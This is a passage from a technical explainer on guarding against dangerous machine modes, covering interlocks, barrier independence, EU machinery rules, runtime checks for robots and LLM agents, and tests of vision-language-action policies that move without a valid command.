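Removing a mode gives the most protection but can bring back the danger the mode was meant to prevent. Crews of the earlier SpaceShipOne unlocked the feather only just before raising it. If SpaceShipTwo's crew did the same, they would discover any jam in the lock too late to turn back. The NTSB suggested looking for a moment to unlock the feather that was less critical but still left time to deal with a jam.

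Engineers can assume that the wrong mode will sometimes start and limit the machine's power so that the result is tolerable. A humanoid robot's arm, for example, would be too slow and weak to break a tooth. Because this limit would also make a martial-arts show dull, operators have a commercial reason to raise it.

An interlock blocks an action unless a stated condition holds. After the accident, Virgin Galactic developed an electromechanical device that prevents pilots from moving the feather locks during critical phases of flight. If the device breaks, it leaves the handle free, and the crew can also override it through actions different from the normal handle movement. In factories, by contrast, a broken interlock must usually stop the machine. The designs differ because a feather that stays locked could kill the crew on re-entry, while a factory robot that won't start is a nuisance. The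 designer has to decide which failure is worse before choosing what a broken interlock does.

An interlock also protects only against the condition it measures. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts the 1981 death of Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant. Opening the safety fence would have cut the robot's power, but Urada climbed over it. He accidentally activated the robot while it was in manual mode, and its arm crushed him. The interlock checked only whether the fence was closed, so it could not detect that he was inside. A sensor that detected people would have checked for this directly, although such a sensor can also miss someone.

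Requiring separate steps to arm and fire protects against a brushed switch or a single stray press. It offers less protection from someone who intends the whole sequence, because with practice, people perform both steps as one. It can also fail if something other than the operator can complete the second step. SpaceShipTwo's feather had one handle that in effect armed it and another that fired it. After the copilot mistakenly used the first, the airflow raised the feather without anyone touching the second.

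A second person can catch an error that the first cannot see. Virgin Galactic adopted a procedure in which one crew member calls for every safety-critical action and another responds. But a second person adds little protection without time to check. On the accident flight, Scaled had not asked the pilot to check the speed for unlocking, because he was too busy during the climb. Warnings also add little protection when they leave no time to act. A "feather not locked" light came on in the cockpit as soon as the locks opened, about a second before the feather began to move.

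### Why independence matters more than numbers

Every barrier sometimes fails, so designers usually combine several. The following calculation shows how much that helps, using rates invented for illustration.

Suppose operators give a fleet of robots 20,000 commands a year and make one dangerous error per 1,000 commands, or 20 errors a year. A barrier that misses 5 per cent of these errors lets through an average of one a year. If a second barrier also misses 5 per cent, independently of the first, an average of 0.05 errors a year get through both, or one every 20 years.

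Now suppose that a tenth of the errors that pass the first barrier also pass the second because of a shared fault, such as a blocked camera that both barriers use. On average, 1 error gets past the first barrier, so 0.1 gets past the second because of the shared fault. The second barrier also misses 5 per cent of the remaining 0.9, which is 0.045. The total is 0.145, nearly three times the figure for independent barriers.

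In general, for *N* commands, an error rate *e*, miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂, and a share *c* of the first barrier's misses that also defeat the second, the expected number of errors that get through is

*N* × *e* × *m*₁ × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*₂].

This is the product of the miss rates when *c* is zero, and the second barrier adds no protection when *c* is one. The next table extends the example to more barriers, each with a miss rate of 5 per cent. The last column assumes the shared cause defeats all of them at once.

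| Number of barriers | Errors a year if all are independent | Errors a year if a tenth of the first barrier's misses defeat the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.145 |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 0.102 |
| 4 | 0.000125 | 0.100 |

If the barriers share a weakness, the result never falls below 0.1, however many the designer adds. Two independent barriers bring it to 0.05, which is better than any number of barriers that share the weakness. A designer who already has two barriers will therefore often gain more by removing a weakness the two share than by adding a third.

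Scaled's fault tree contained this kind of flaw. Its engineers had counted the left and right actuation systems as two things that would both have to fail. Unlocking early defeated both at once, because the same airflow pushed against both and neither was strong enough to resist it. NASA warns in its standard that duplicate systems may fail together under conditions nobody anticipated, and that even two different systems can fail together if their power runs through one conduit and something severs it.

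Crew members are also poor checks on each other when they read the same display or hold the same wrong belief about the mode. At Nagoya, the captain knew the mode and still repeated an order that made matters worse. An attendant watching the children from the floor is a more independent check than a colleague looking at the remote control over the operator's shoulder.

A robot might have both a camera that looks for people and a fixed limit on motor force. A coat over the lens would disable the camera but not affect the force limit. Two cameras running the same learned model are much less independent, since an unusual costume that causes one to fail will probably cause the other to fail too.

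NASA also cautions that the complexity added by a fault-tolerant design may make the whole system less safe. A device that blocks the feather locks, for instance, could fail and keep them shut when the crew needs them open. Scaled's programme manager therefore had a point about complexity, but it did not justify having no barrier against a single fatal error.

### What the law and the standards require

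The European Union's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 comes close to making this design goal a legal duty. The regulation will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe. Under its safety requirements, "reasonably foreseeable human errors during operation shall not lead to hazardous situations." Manufacturers must first eliminate hazards or minimise risks through design, then add protective measures, and only then tell users about any remaining risks.

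Several of the Regulation's detailed requirements bear on dangerous modes:

- **Unexpected start.** A machine may start, restart or significantly change its operating conditions only when someone voluntarily operates a control. A machine in automatic mode may do these things by itself if no hazardous situation results.
- **Mode selection.** If different modes need different protective measures or working procedures, the machine must have a selector that locks in each position, and each position must be clearly identifiable and correspond to one mode. The manufacturer may instead use a method that restricts certain functions to certain categories of operator.
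- **Shared controls.** Where one control can perform several actions, the machine must clearly display the action it is about to perform and, where necessary, ask for confirmation.
- **Work with protection switched off.** If a mode allows a machine to run without a guard or protective device, selecting it must disable all other modes. Dangerous functions may then run only under reduced-risk conditions and only while the operator keeps acting on the control, and nobody must be able to set them off by triggering a sensor. If the manufacturer can't meet all these conditions, the selector must activate other measures that keep the work area safe.
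- **Lost connections.** The failure of a wireless link must not lead to a hazardous situation.

The rule on starting would not by itself stop an operator from pressing "kick" instead of "wave", because that person has voluntarily operated a control. The broader duty concerning human error would require the manufacturer to plan for the wrong press, but it covers only reasonably foreseeable errors. Where current technology cannot meet one of the Regulation's objectives, the manufacturer must come as close as possible.

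The kind of error that the Xiangyang museum described could also happen under the Regulation. The Regulation requires either that the operator can make sure nobody is in the danger zone or that the control system prevents a start while someone is there, so a manufacturer can choose to rely on the operator's view. The safe distance from a mobile robot is harder to judge because the danger zone moves with the robot. For machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy, the Regulation also requires the control system to keep them within their defined task and movement space.

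A mode selector with one position per mode also suits a factory press better than a robot that takes spoken requests. For the robot, the nearest equivalent would be to let only trained staff start vigorous routines. This would keep customers from starting one, but a tired employee could still do so by mistake.

The EU's rules on AI in machinery are still incomplete. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation, and the European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them. EUROGIP notes that harmonised standards for AI under the Regulation are not yet available, but the Regulation's essential safety requirements apply in full in the meantime.

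The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization updated in 2025. Posch explains that its first part addresses robot manufacturers and its second covers complete systems and their integration. In manual mode, industrial robots conventionally move at no more than 250 millimetres per second, and only while the operator holds an enabling switch. This convention combines a speed limit with the kind of sustained action that reduced mode errors in Sellen and colleagues' experiment.

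A humanoid that performs in a restaurant is not an industrial robot. ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers personal care robots, but a robot that kicks for an audience does not clearly belong to any of its original categories, which were mobile servants, physical assistants and machines that carry people.

The Machinery Regulation requires a normal stop to end with the power to the actuators cut off, but a two-legged robot falls over without power, possibly onto someone. The Regulation allows a monitored stop with the power still on where operation requires it. In 2025 an ISO working group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance.

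## How can a machine test whether a command fits its surroundings?

A context check tests whether a commanded mode suits the present situation, before the mode starts and sometimes while it runs. It extends the idea of an interlock to places without fences. The interlock on a factory robot's fence tests only whether the gate is closed. A robot that dances among restaurant tables has no fence, and a guest who moves a chair can change whether a dance is safe.

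The check compares the command with the machine's surroundings and doesn't need to establish what the operator meant, so it can catch a wrong press, a forgotten setting or a bad decision. It will also let some errors through. If an operator presses "dance" instead of "wave" in an empty hall, the machine will dance, which is a nuisance but hurts nobody.

### The mechanism step by step

1. **List the preconditions.** For each mode, the designer writes down what must be true before the mode may start, such as how much clear floor it needs.
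2. **Sense the situation.** The machine measures what the list refers to, with cameras, range sensors or a query to a database.
3. **Compare.** Each condition comes out true, false or unknown.
4. **Respond.** The machine runs the mode, runs a weaker version, defers (holds the command and asks the operator for more information) or refuses.
5. **Keep checking.** The machine repeats the comparison while the mode runs, and stops or weakens the mode if a condition fails.

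An imaginary dancing robot has arms that reach 0.7 m from the centre of its body. Its feet drift by up to 0.3 m during the routine, and its sensors can misjudge a distance by 0.1 m. The dance therefore needs 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.1 m of clear space all round. To wave, the robot stands still and moves its hand no more than 0.4 m from its centre, so it needs 0.5 m after allowing for the same sensor error. If there is a table 0.6 m away, the robot has room to wave but not to dance.

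A table stays put, but a person can walk in after the dance has started. ISO 13855, the international standard for positioning safeguards on machinery, has a formula for this. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, sets out the 2024 version. With simpler letters than the standard's, it is

*S* = *v* × *T* + *R* + *Z*.

*S* is the distance from the danger zone at which the sensor must detect a person, and *v* is their approach speed, which the standard sets at 1.6 m/s for walking. *T* is the time from detection until the machine stops, *R* is how far a hand can reach past the sensor before it reacts, and *Z* allows for uncertainties such as measurement error.

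Suppose the robot stops within 0.5 s. A person covers 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 m in that time. If the sensor detects the nearest part of the body, *R* is zero, and *Z* is the same 0.1 m as before, so *S* is 0.9 m. The danger zone extends 1.0 m from where the robot began, counting arm reach and drift, so the robot must begin stopping when anyone comes within 1.9 m of that point. The standard adds another term when the hazard moves, but here the 0.3 m of drift already covers it.

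The possible responses to the command "dance" would then look like this:

| What the sensors report | Response |
|---|---|
| No object within 1.1 m and nobody within 1.9 m | Run the dance |
| A table at 0.6 m and nobody within 1.9 m | Run a weaker version, the wave |
| No image from one camera | Defer, and ask the operator to clear the lens |
| A child at 0.4 m | Refuse |

Half a second is optimistic for a real humanoid. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that a Unitree G1 took 0.3 to 1.0 s to stop during a simple carrying task. Detection and radio delays brought the worst case to about 1.1 s. In that time a walking person covers 1.76 m, so the distance in the example grows from 1.9 m to about 2.9 m. Stopping would probably take longer during a kick, because a robot standing on one leg usually has to put the other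 foot down first.

The standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), also leaves out some of the people most at risk. It doesn't cover running, jumping or falling, and it applies to people aged 14 and over. The girl in Xiangyang was five. A child who runs at 3 m/s towards a robot that needs 1.1 s to stop covers 3.3 m, so the robot would need to react at 4.4 m. Few restaurants have that much room between tables, so a robot that followed the rule would almost never dance in one.

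Under the half-second assumption, even the wave would need 1.3 m between the robot and the nearest person, which is too far for a greeting. The designer can remove the need for that distance by making the wave so slow and light that a touch does no harm. The check then only has to keep the robot out of modes in which a touch would be harmful.

### Running a weaker version, and checking while it runs

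Factories already use a graded response. In the robot cells that *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes, a laser scanner watches an inner and an outer field around an arm. The arm moves at full speed while the outer field is clear and stops when somebody enters the inner one. In between, with the person at distance *x*, and the two boundaries at *x*₀ and *x*₁, the controller multiplies the normal speed by

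(*x* − *x*₀) / (*x*₁ − *x*₀).

With boundaries at 1.9 and 2.9 m, the robot would move at half speed when a person is 2.4 m away. This rule is simple enough for the safety assessor to understand. A humanoid can't always use it, though, because it needs the right timing to stay upright during a spin or a high kick. Its weaker version of a command will more often be a different routine than a slower one.

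Checking during the mode also takes more than comparing the present distance with a limit. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but it can no longer avoid doing so. For a machine that approaches an obstacle at speed *u* and can brake at a rate *a*, the distance *x* is enough only if

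*u*² ≤ 2*ax*.

A robot that walks towards a person at 1 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s² must begin braking at least half a metre away, plus whatever distance it covers while reacting. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) builds this kind of prediction into a robot arm's controller, which predicts the smallest distance to the person over the whole stop. The prediction is harder to write as a formula for a humanoid, because it must also keep its balance. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) instead trains a neural network in simulation to estimate whether the robot could still stop safely from its current posture, so that it can begin stopping before a safe stop becomes impossible. The monitor also ran on a real humanoid, but a learned estimate can be wrong in postures unlike those in its training.

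The designer must also decide what happens after a stop. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two kinds of system. One hands control back as soon as the danger has passed, while a "latched" system waits for a separate release condition. A dancing robot should latch, because otherwise a child hovering at the 1.9 m line would repeatedly stop it and restart it without a command from the operator.

### Where the idea comes from

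Engineers call the general approach runtime assurance. A simple, trusted mechanism monitors a complicated controller that nobody can fully verify, and takes over when the controller is about to cause harm. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described an influential version called Simplex in a 2001 paper, according to Crenshaw (2008), a dissertation from the same university. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists three parts of Simplex: a high-performance controller without safety guarantees, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that determines when to switch between them.

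Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose a fast sorting program is too complicated to verify. A simple checker can still confirm in one pass that its output is in order, provided the program could only rearrange the items, not change them. If the output is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, whatever does the fast sorting, and Sha points out that the fast sorter could even be a human.

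Sha counts human operators among the components that nobody can verify. His example is a hospital pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine, where the whole system has to be safe even if the patient uses the button unsafely. In physical systems a monitor often can't tell whether a command is correct, so under Sha's rule it rejects only commands that might take the system out of the region where the safe controller can recover it. This check doesn't depend on what the operator expected the command to do.

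The approach has since spread to learned controllers. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, compute the recoverable region while the robot runs, so it can vary with context. Their system kept a mobile robot safe under injected faults while a controller trained to imitate examples drove it. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose a Simplex layer for machines that use large pretrained models, but their paper is a research agenda and does not report a test.

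Another line of work began with robots that take instructions in ordinary language. A language model asked to help with a spilled drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner even if the room has none. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a system built at Google that weighs each suggestion by what the robot can do. The language model estimates how useful each skill would be as the next step. A second model, trained on the outcomes of earlier attempts, estimates the chance that the skill will work from the robot's current state. SayCan multiplies the two numbers, runs the skill with the highest product, and repeats.

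With invented numbers, "pick up the vacuum cleaner" might score 0.6 for usefulness and 0.02 for feasibility, for a product of 0.012. "Find a sponge" might score 0.3 and 0.9, for a product of 0.27, so SayCan would choose it. The researchers tested SayCan on 101 real-world tasks, and weighing suggestions by feasibility nearly doubled performance over systems without it.

SayCan scores feasibility, but a harmful action can be feasible. A robot can complete a kick with a child in range about as reliably as without one, so SayCan's feasibility model would score the kick about the same in both cases. SayCan also ranks skills against each other, whereas a context check must be able to reject all of them.

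### How agent designs state preconditions

For a software agent, the surroundings are files, accounts and records, and the modes are the tools it may call. Recent designs attach conditions to each tool. In *Soteria* (2026), every tool has a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its result, and separate rules can govern the order of calls. One such rule lets an agent cancel a reservation only after looking up the same reservation. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a general way for a developer to combine any tool with any condition, making a new tool that does exactly what the original does but can start only in states where the condition holds.

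The designs differ in what happens when a condition fails. *ToolGate* (2026) skips a tool whose precondition doesn't hold and tries the next candidate, reporting failure if none qualifies. According to *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), each AgentSpec rule consists of a triggering event, a condition to test and an action to enforce. Robot agents are adopting the same pattern. In EMERGE-Policy, a system by Fang, Yu and colleagues (2026), one component can test preconditions before a movement and another monitors for deviations during it. After a failure, the system tries a local repair, then makes a new plan if the repair doesn't work.

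Developers can also extract preconditions from the command itself. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents, which often refer to files or software packages that don't exist. It parses each proposed action, lists the conditions the action depends on, and checks whether they hold in the live project. On 2,508 expert-labelled actions, 94 per cent of its warnings were right, and its combined accuracy score implies that it caught about 72 per cent of the faulty actions. Like SayCan, it tests whether an action can work, so a command to delete the wrong folder passes if the folder exists.

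Where a condition sits matters as much as what it requires. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, sort conditions by what it takes to break them:

- A prompt-only condition is an instruction to the model, such as "never delete live data". It fails whenever the model errs or other text misleads it.
- A code-checked condition is a test in the surrounding program, which fails only if the test has a bug.
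- A capability-bound condition can't fail, because the model never receives the tool that would break it.

A capability-bound condition is the software equivalent of removing a dangerous mode. Weng and colleagues studied 40 popular open-source agent systems and found that 67 per cent of the conditions shaping the request to the model were prompt-only.

### When does a check pay?

Checks take time and money, and they sometimes block good commands. Let *p* be the chance that a command is wrong for its situation, *d* the share of wrong commands that the check catches, and *H* the average harm when a wrong command runs. Let *f* be the share of good commands that the check blocks (its false-stop rate), *D* the harm from blocking a good command, and *K* the time and money spent running the check once.

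Without a check, the expected loss per command is *pH*. With one, it is *p*(1 − *d*)*H* for the wrong commands the check misses, plus (1 − *p*)*fD* for the good ones it blocks, plus *K*. The check pays when the second total is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

*p* · *d* · *H* > (1 − *p*) · *f* · *D* + *K*.

The table applies this to a restaurant robot's dance and to the emergency brake of a warehouse vehicle. All the inputs are invented.

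| | Dance | Emergency brake |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the command is wrong, *p* | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Detection rate, *d* | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Harm if a wrong command runs, *H* | $5,000 | $200 |
| False-stop rate, *f* | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Cost of blocking a good command, *D* | $20 | $50,000 |
| Running cost, *K* | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Expected harm prevented per command | $4.50 | $9.00 |
| Expected cost of checking per command | $1.10 | $475.10 |

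The dance check prevents about four times as much harm as it causes, even though only one dance command in a thousand is wrong and the check blocks one good dance in twenty. It would stop being worthwhile if the error rate fell below about 1 in 4,100, or if it blocked more than 22 per cent of good dances. The brake check does far more harm than good, although people press the brake wrongly fifty times as often, because blocking a needed stop can cause a collision, while a needless stop wastes a little time and perhaps spills a load. To do more good than harm, the brake check would have to block fewer than about 1 in 5,300 good brake commands.

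Delay alone can make a check on a brake command unacceptable. StateMirror's median time per check was 1.5 milliseconds, compared with 17.73 seconds for the language model that Shan and colleagues tested it against. A vehicle moving at 2 m/s travels 3 mm during the faster check and 35 m during the slower one.

Nobody is likely to know *p* well, so the formula is most useful where one side is far larger than the other, as in both examples. It also adds together losses that fall on different people. The restaurant loses the $20 when the check blocks a good dance, but the guest suffers most of the harm when a bad one runs, so an owner who counts only the restaurant's losses will buy too few checks. Deferring to the operator can reduce *D*, because confirming a good command may take only a moment, but it also reduces *d* if operators confirm bad commands too.

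### Commands towards a safe state

The dance and the brake differ in the direction of the command. A command into danger usually has a large *H* and a small *D*, and a command out of danger has the reverse. A machine should therefore check commands that start or prolong a dangerous mode, but let commands towards a safe state (a condition the system can enter and stay in without causing harm) pass unchecked. Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposes the same asymmetry for software agents, which could switch at once to a mode that reduces their authority but would need the owner's approval for one that expands it. This design has not been implemented.

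No test may block or delay an unchecked command, but the machine can still determine how to carry it out. A humanoid robot that freezes in mid-step may fall on somebody, so its controller should accept a stop command immediately and finish the step before stopping.

The designer also has to be right about which state is safe. Unlocking SpaceShipTwo's feather was a step towards safety at Mach 1.4, but at Mach 0.8 it destroyed the craft. A machine should accept a command without checking it only if the command leads to safety from every state in which somebody might give it. A mode that is easy to enter for good reason should be just as easy to leave. Pilots must be able to enter go-around mode on the A300 instantly, so a check on the "go" lever would have been a mistake, but the crew at Nagoya entered the mode by accident and couldn't get out of it.

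### How a check can go wrong

Sometimes the machine can't tell whether a condition holds. Zheng and colleagues recommend that a perception component then report "unknown" instead of passing on a doubtful fact, but the designer still has to decide what the machine does next. StateMirror lets the action go ahead. That is reasonable for a coding agent, which needs a median of three extra steps to recover from a reference to something that isn't there. Before a dance near people, the machine should treat "unknown" as "no". But too many refusals are also dangerous, because operators may disable the check. Hobbs and colleagues mention a pilot who warned that after one needless intervention, pilots would probably switch off a system that prevents crashes into the ground.

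Conditions can also change between the check and the action. Computer scientists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the term to agents that read something in one step and act on it in the next. When an agent operates a web browser, the page can change while the model chooses its next click. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) proposes checking for relevant changes immediately before the click. This shortens the gap but doesn't close it, because a browser offers no way to check and click in a single step. A robot performing a dance has the same problem for as long as it moves, so it has to keep checking until it stops.

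A check can't test a precondition that nobody wrote down. The dancing robot's list, for example, omits wet floors and a waiter carrying hot soup at the edge of the room. Weng and colleagues measured how common such omissions are. One AI model derived the conditions that each use of a language model needed, without seeing the code, another extracted the conditions the code contained, and human reviewers checked the results. Of 496 places where the programs called a model, 82 per cent had checks both before and after the call, but only 5.3 per cent met every condition they needed. One coding agent tested whether a reply contained code to run, but never whether anyone had approved running it. The researchers could trigger 38 of the 60 underlying faults they examined, and adding the missing condition in code stopped all 38. Broad conditions such as "nothing within 1.1 m" help because they cover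 tables, prams and hanging lamps without naming them, while a list of forbidden objects will always be incomplete.

A failure is hardest to notice when the check relies on the same false information as the command. Suppose a customer-service agent takes down the wrong reservation number, then looks up that reservation and cancels it. This satisfies *Soteria*'s rule because the lookup matches the cancellation, but a stranger loses a booking. Likewise, an operator who steers by the robot's own camera can't see a toddler below its field of view, and a check that uses the same camera won't detect the toddler either. In both cases, *c* in the earlier calculation for two barriers approaches one, so the second barrier adds almost nothing.

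The machine can check a command against a separate source of information, such as the name on the booking or a range sensor at knee height. It should also test that source. Hobbs and colleagues suggest monitoring for missing signals and for readings outside a reasonable range. In a busy restaurant, a range sensor whose reading hasn't changed in ten minutes has probably failed, and the machine should treat the distance as unknown.

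## Do learned robot policies notice that a command is out of place?

In tests published in 2026, robots running learned policies almost never stayed still when a command didn't fit what their cameras showed. A learned policy receives camera images together with the command, so in principle its training could lead it to stay still in such cases. That could spare people some of the work of writing down conditions for a context check outside the robot's controller.

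"Noticing" here means only that the robot behaves differently when the command is bad. It covers three separate abilities:

- **Noticing that no task was given.** The microphone picks up a remark about the weather, and the robot stays where it is.
- **Noticing that a task is impossible.** An operator asks for a banana in a kitchen that has none.
- **Noticing that a possible task is unsuitable here.** An operator asks for a vigorous dance beside a laid table.

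These abilities need different information. Recognizing that no task was given usually requires only the words of the command. Recognizing that a task is impossible also requires a view of the scene and some record of what the robot can do. Recognizing that a task is unsuitable requires judging its consequences, and only that ability would have helped at Haidilao.

### Why policies act by default

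Most of the tests concern vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which are learned models that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. Developers usually train them by imitation. A person steers a robot arm through a task, such as putting a bowl on a plate, while a computer records the images, the instruction and the movement at each step. Training then adjusts the policy π to make this sum small:

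Σ *L*(π(*o*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ), *a*ᵢ)

For each recorded step *i*, *o*ᵢ is the data from the cameras and joint sensors, *c*ᵢ is the command, and *a*ᵢ is the movement the person made. *L* measures how much the policy's movement differs from the person's.

In this kind of data, every command is valid and the right response is always to carry it out. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* that each demonstration begins with a task instruction and ends when the task is complete, so holding still is never the right response. The sum above therefore does not penalize a policy that starts moving whatever the command is, or without one.

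Developers also delete pauses that get into the data by accident. *OpenVLA* (2024), which introduced a widely used open policy, describes a dataset in which the first step of every demonstration recorded no movement. Policies trained on it often froze, so the developers removed that step. For a set of simulated tasks called LIBERO, they removed every step without movement, along with 307 of 2,000 demonstrations that failed to complete the task. The most likely output of RT-2-X, an older policy they used for comparison, was often to stay still. They could not retrain it, so they always used its second most likely output.

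These fixes were sensible, because the pauses had nothing to do with bad commands and keeping them would have taught a policy to freeze during valid tasks. But the fixes also show how thoroughly the usual methods treat standing still as a defect.

### What six policies did without a task

Jang and colleagues tested six checkpoints (saved versions of trained models) from five model families in one simulated LIBERO kitchen, where a robot arm can perform ten tasks, such as opening a drawer or turning on the stove. They used 200 starting states with slightly different object positions and ran each state under several instructions with the same random seeds, so any systematic difference between the runs comes from the instruction.

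Each checkpoint received the original instruction, an empty one, the vague request "do something" and the nonsense string "xxx". Some also received paraphrases, irrelevant remarks such as "the sky is blue", the instruction for another task in the kitchen, requests for absent objects, and requests for impossible actions such as "eat the cream cheese".

Most evaluations record only whether the robot completed the task the experimenter intended. Jang and colleagues checked after every step whether the robot had completed any of the ten tasks. They counted an episode as a "non-start" only if the arm touched nothing, completed nothing and stayed within 5 cm of its starting position.

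| Checkpoint | Completed the original task when asked | Completed any task: empty instruction | Completed any task: "do something" | Completed any task: "xxx" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's version | 96.0% | 43.5% | 51.5% | 49.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, the researchers' version | 92.5% | 63.0% | 60.5% | 63.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 86.5% |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
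| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 34.0% |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% | 68.0% | 64.5% |

No checkpoint held still in any of these episodes. With an empty instruction, five of the six completed an unrequested task in 30.5 to 94.0 per cent of episodes. The sixth, SmolVLA, rarely finished anything, but in 198 of its 200 empty-instruction episodes the first thing it touched was the stove.

Without an instruction, each checkpoint performed one or two tasks more often than the rest. π0.5 put the bowl on the plate in 119 of 200 episodes, and the researchers' version of GR00T turned on the stove in 45. An operator could not reliably predict the next outcome from these tendencies. When the researchers reran the GR00T checkpoints from the same starting state with a different random seed, the outcome was the same in only 47 to 65 per cent of cases.

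The usual measure of success, completion of the original task, would miss most of this. With an empty instruction, the researchers' GR00T completed the original task in 6.5 per cent of episodes, which makes it look almost inactive, but it completed some task in 63.0 per cent.

The researchers tested only the two GR00T checkpoints with another task's instruction and with the impossible requests. When asked for another task in the kitchen, the checkpoints completed it in 92.0 and 96.0 per cent of episodes, about as often as they completed the original. When the request was impossible, they started in all 400 episodes and completed some other task in 61.0 and 73.0 per cent. The researchers' checkpoint, the only one also given a request for an absent object, responded in much the same way. In these tests, the instruction selected the task but did not affect whether the robot started.

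Whether the instruction determines which task a policy performs depends on the scene. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, swapped one task's instruction for another's. A policy carried out the new instruction in 97 per cent of trials in a scene where only the words identified the task, but a policy of the same design never did so in scenes where the layout revealed the task. On the same episodes, π0.5 followed the new instruction 28 per cent of the time and completed neither task 42 per cent of the time.

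Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found that policies often ignore a changed command on physical robots as well as in simulation. They named a different object from the one that the robot usually picked up in a scene, with the new object visible and within reach. π0.5 still went for the usual object in 80.8 per cent of trials, and GR00T N1.7 did so in 94.2 per cent. In simulation, the figure ranged from 86.5 to 98.3 per cent across four policies. The researchers could read the newly named object from the policies' internal activations with high accuracy, but this information rarely determined the movement.

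A policy that follows the scene rather than the command will sometimes ignore a wrong command, but this is not reliable protection because it ignores correct commands just as readily. An operator who asks for the spoon may get the knife if the robot usually picks up the knife from that table.

Jang and colleagues ran their tests in simulation, with a single kitchen layout. None of the ten tasks was designed to be hazardous, and the researchers did not measure harm. They found in two checkpoints with the same architecture that language determines which task the robot performs but not whether it starts. Their finding that no policy held still is broader, covering five model families, and the explanation based on training data applies to any policy that learns only from completed tasks.

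### Three attempts to make the robots hold still

The simplest remedy tested was to put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction. All six checkpoints moved in every episode even with this sentence. It made three of them complete more unrequested tasks, and it left SmolVLA almost unable to do requested ones. A VLA policy has no separate channel for rules about when to act, so the sentence became part of the task description. Only one wording was tested.

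Their second remedy was a gate outside the policy. Before the robot moves, the gate obtains two short movement plans from the policy for the same camera image and random seed, one with the given instruction and one with an empty instruction. It computes the distance *d* between the plans and lets the robot start only if

*d* > τ.

Otherwise it holds the arm still for the whole episode. To set the threshold τ for each checkpoint, the researchers ran the same instruction repeatedly with different random seeds and took the 95th percentile of the differences between the resulting plans. For their version of GR00T, τ was 1.179. The median distance was 0.227 for "do something" and 2.670 for a real instruction, so the gate could easily separate the two.

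| Checkpoint | Success on real instructions, no remedy | With the added sentence | With the gate | Held still by the gate when no task was given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's version | 96.0% | 94.5% | 97.0% | 99.0–100% |
| GR00T N1.7, the researchers' version | 92.5% | 88.0% | 91.5% | 98.5–100% |
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 96.0% | 73.5% | 66.0–100% |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 1.0% | 67.5% | 100% |
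| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 82.0% | 95.5% | 96.0–100% |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 80.0% | 87.5% | 100% |

The gate worked for five checkpoints but not for π0.5, where it let through 34.0 per cent of the "xxx" episodes and blocked 22.0 per cent of real instructions. The blocked instructions were mostly for three tasks, one of which was the task π0.5 performed most often without an instruction. This suggests that when the operator asks for what the robot would have done anyway, the command hardly changes the plan, so the gate mistakes it for an empty one.

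The gate therefore tests whether a command changes the robot's plan, not whether the command is right. If an operator pressed "kick" instead of "wave", the first movement would change a great deal and the gate would let the command through. The gate also can't keep checking during the task. By step 75 of an episode, the plans for different real instructions were so similar that 94.6 per cent of pairs fell within the threshold, so a later check would stop good tasks as well.

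The third remedy added the missing examples to the training data. The researchers trained GR00T on 200 demonstrations and replaced the instruction in about 15 per cent of the samples with an empty string, a neutral sentence or random letters. In those samples, the correct response was not to move. They repeated the training with three random seeds.

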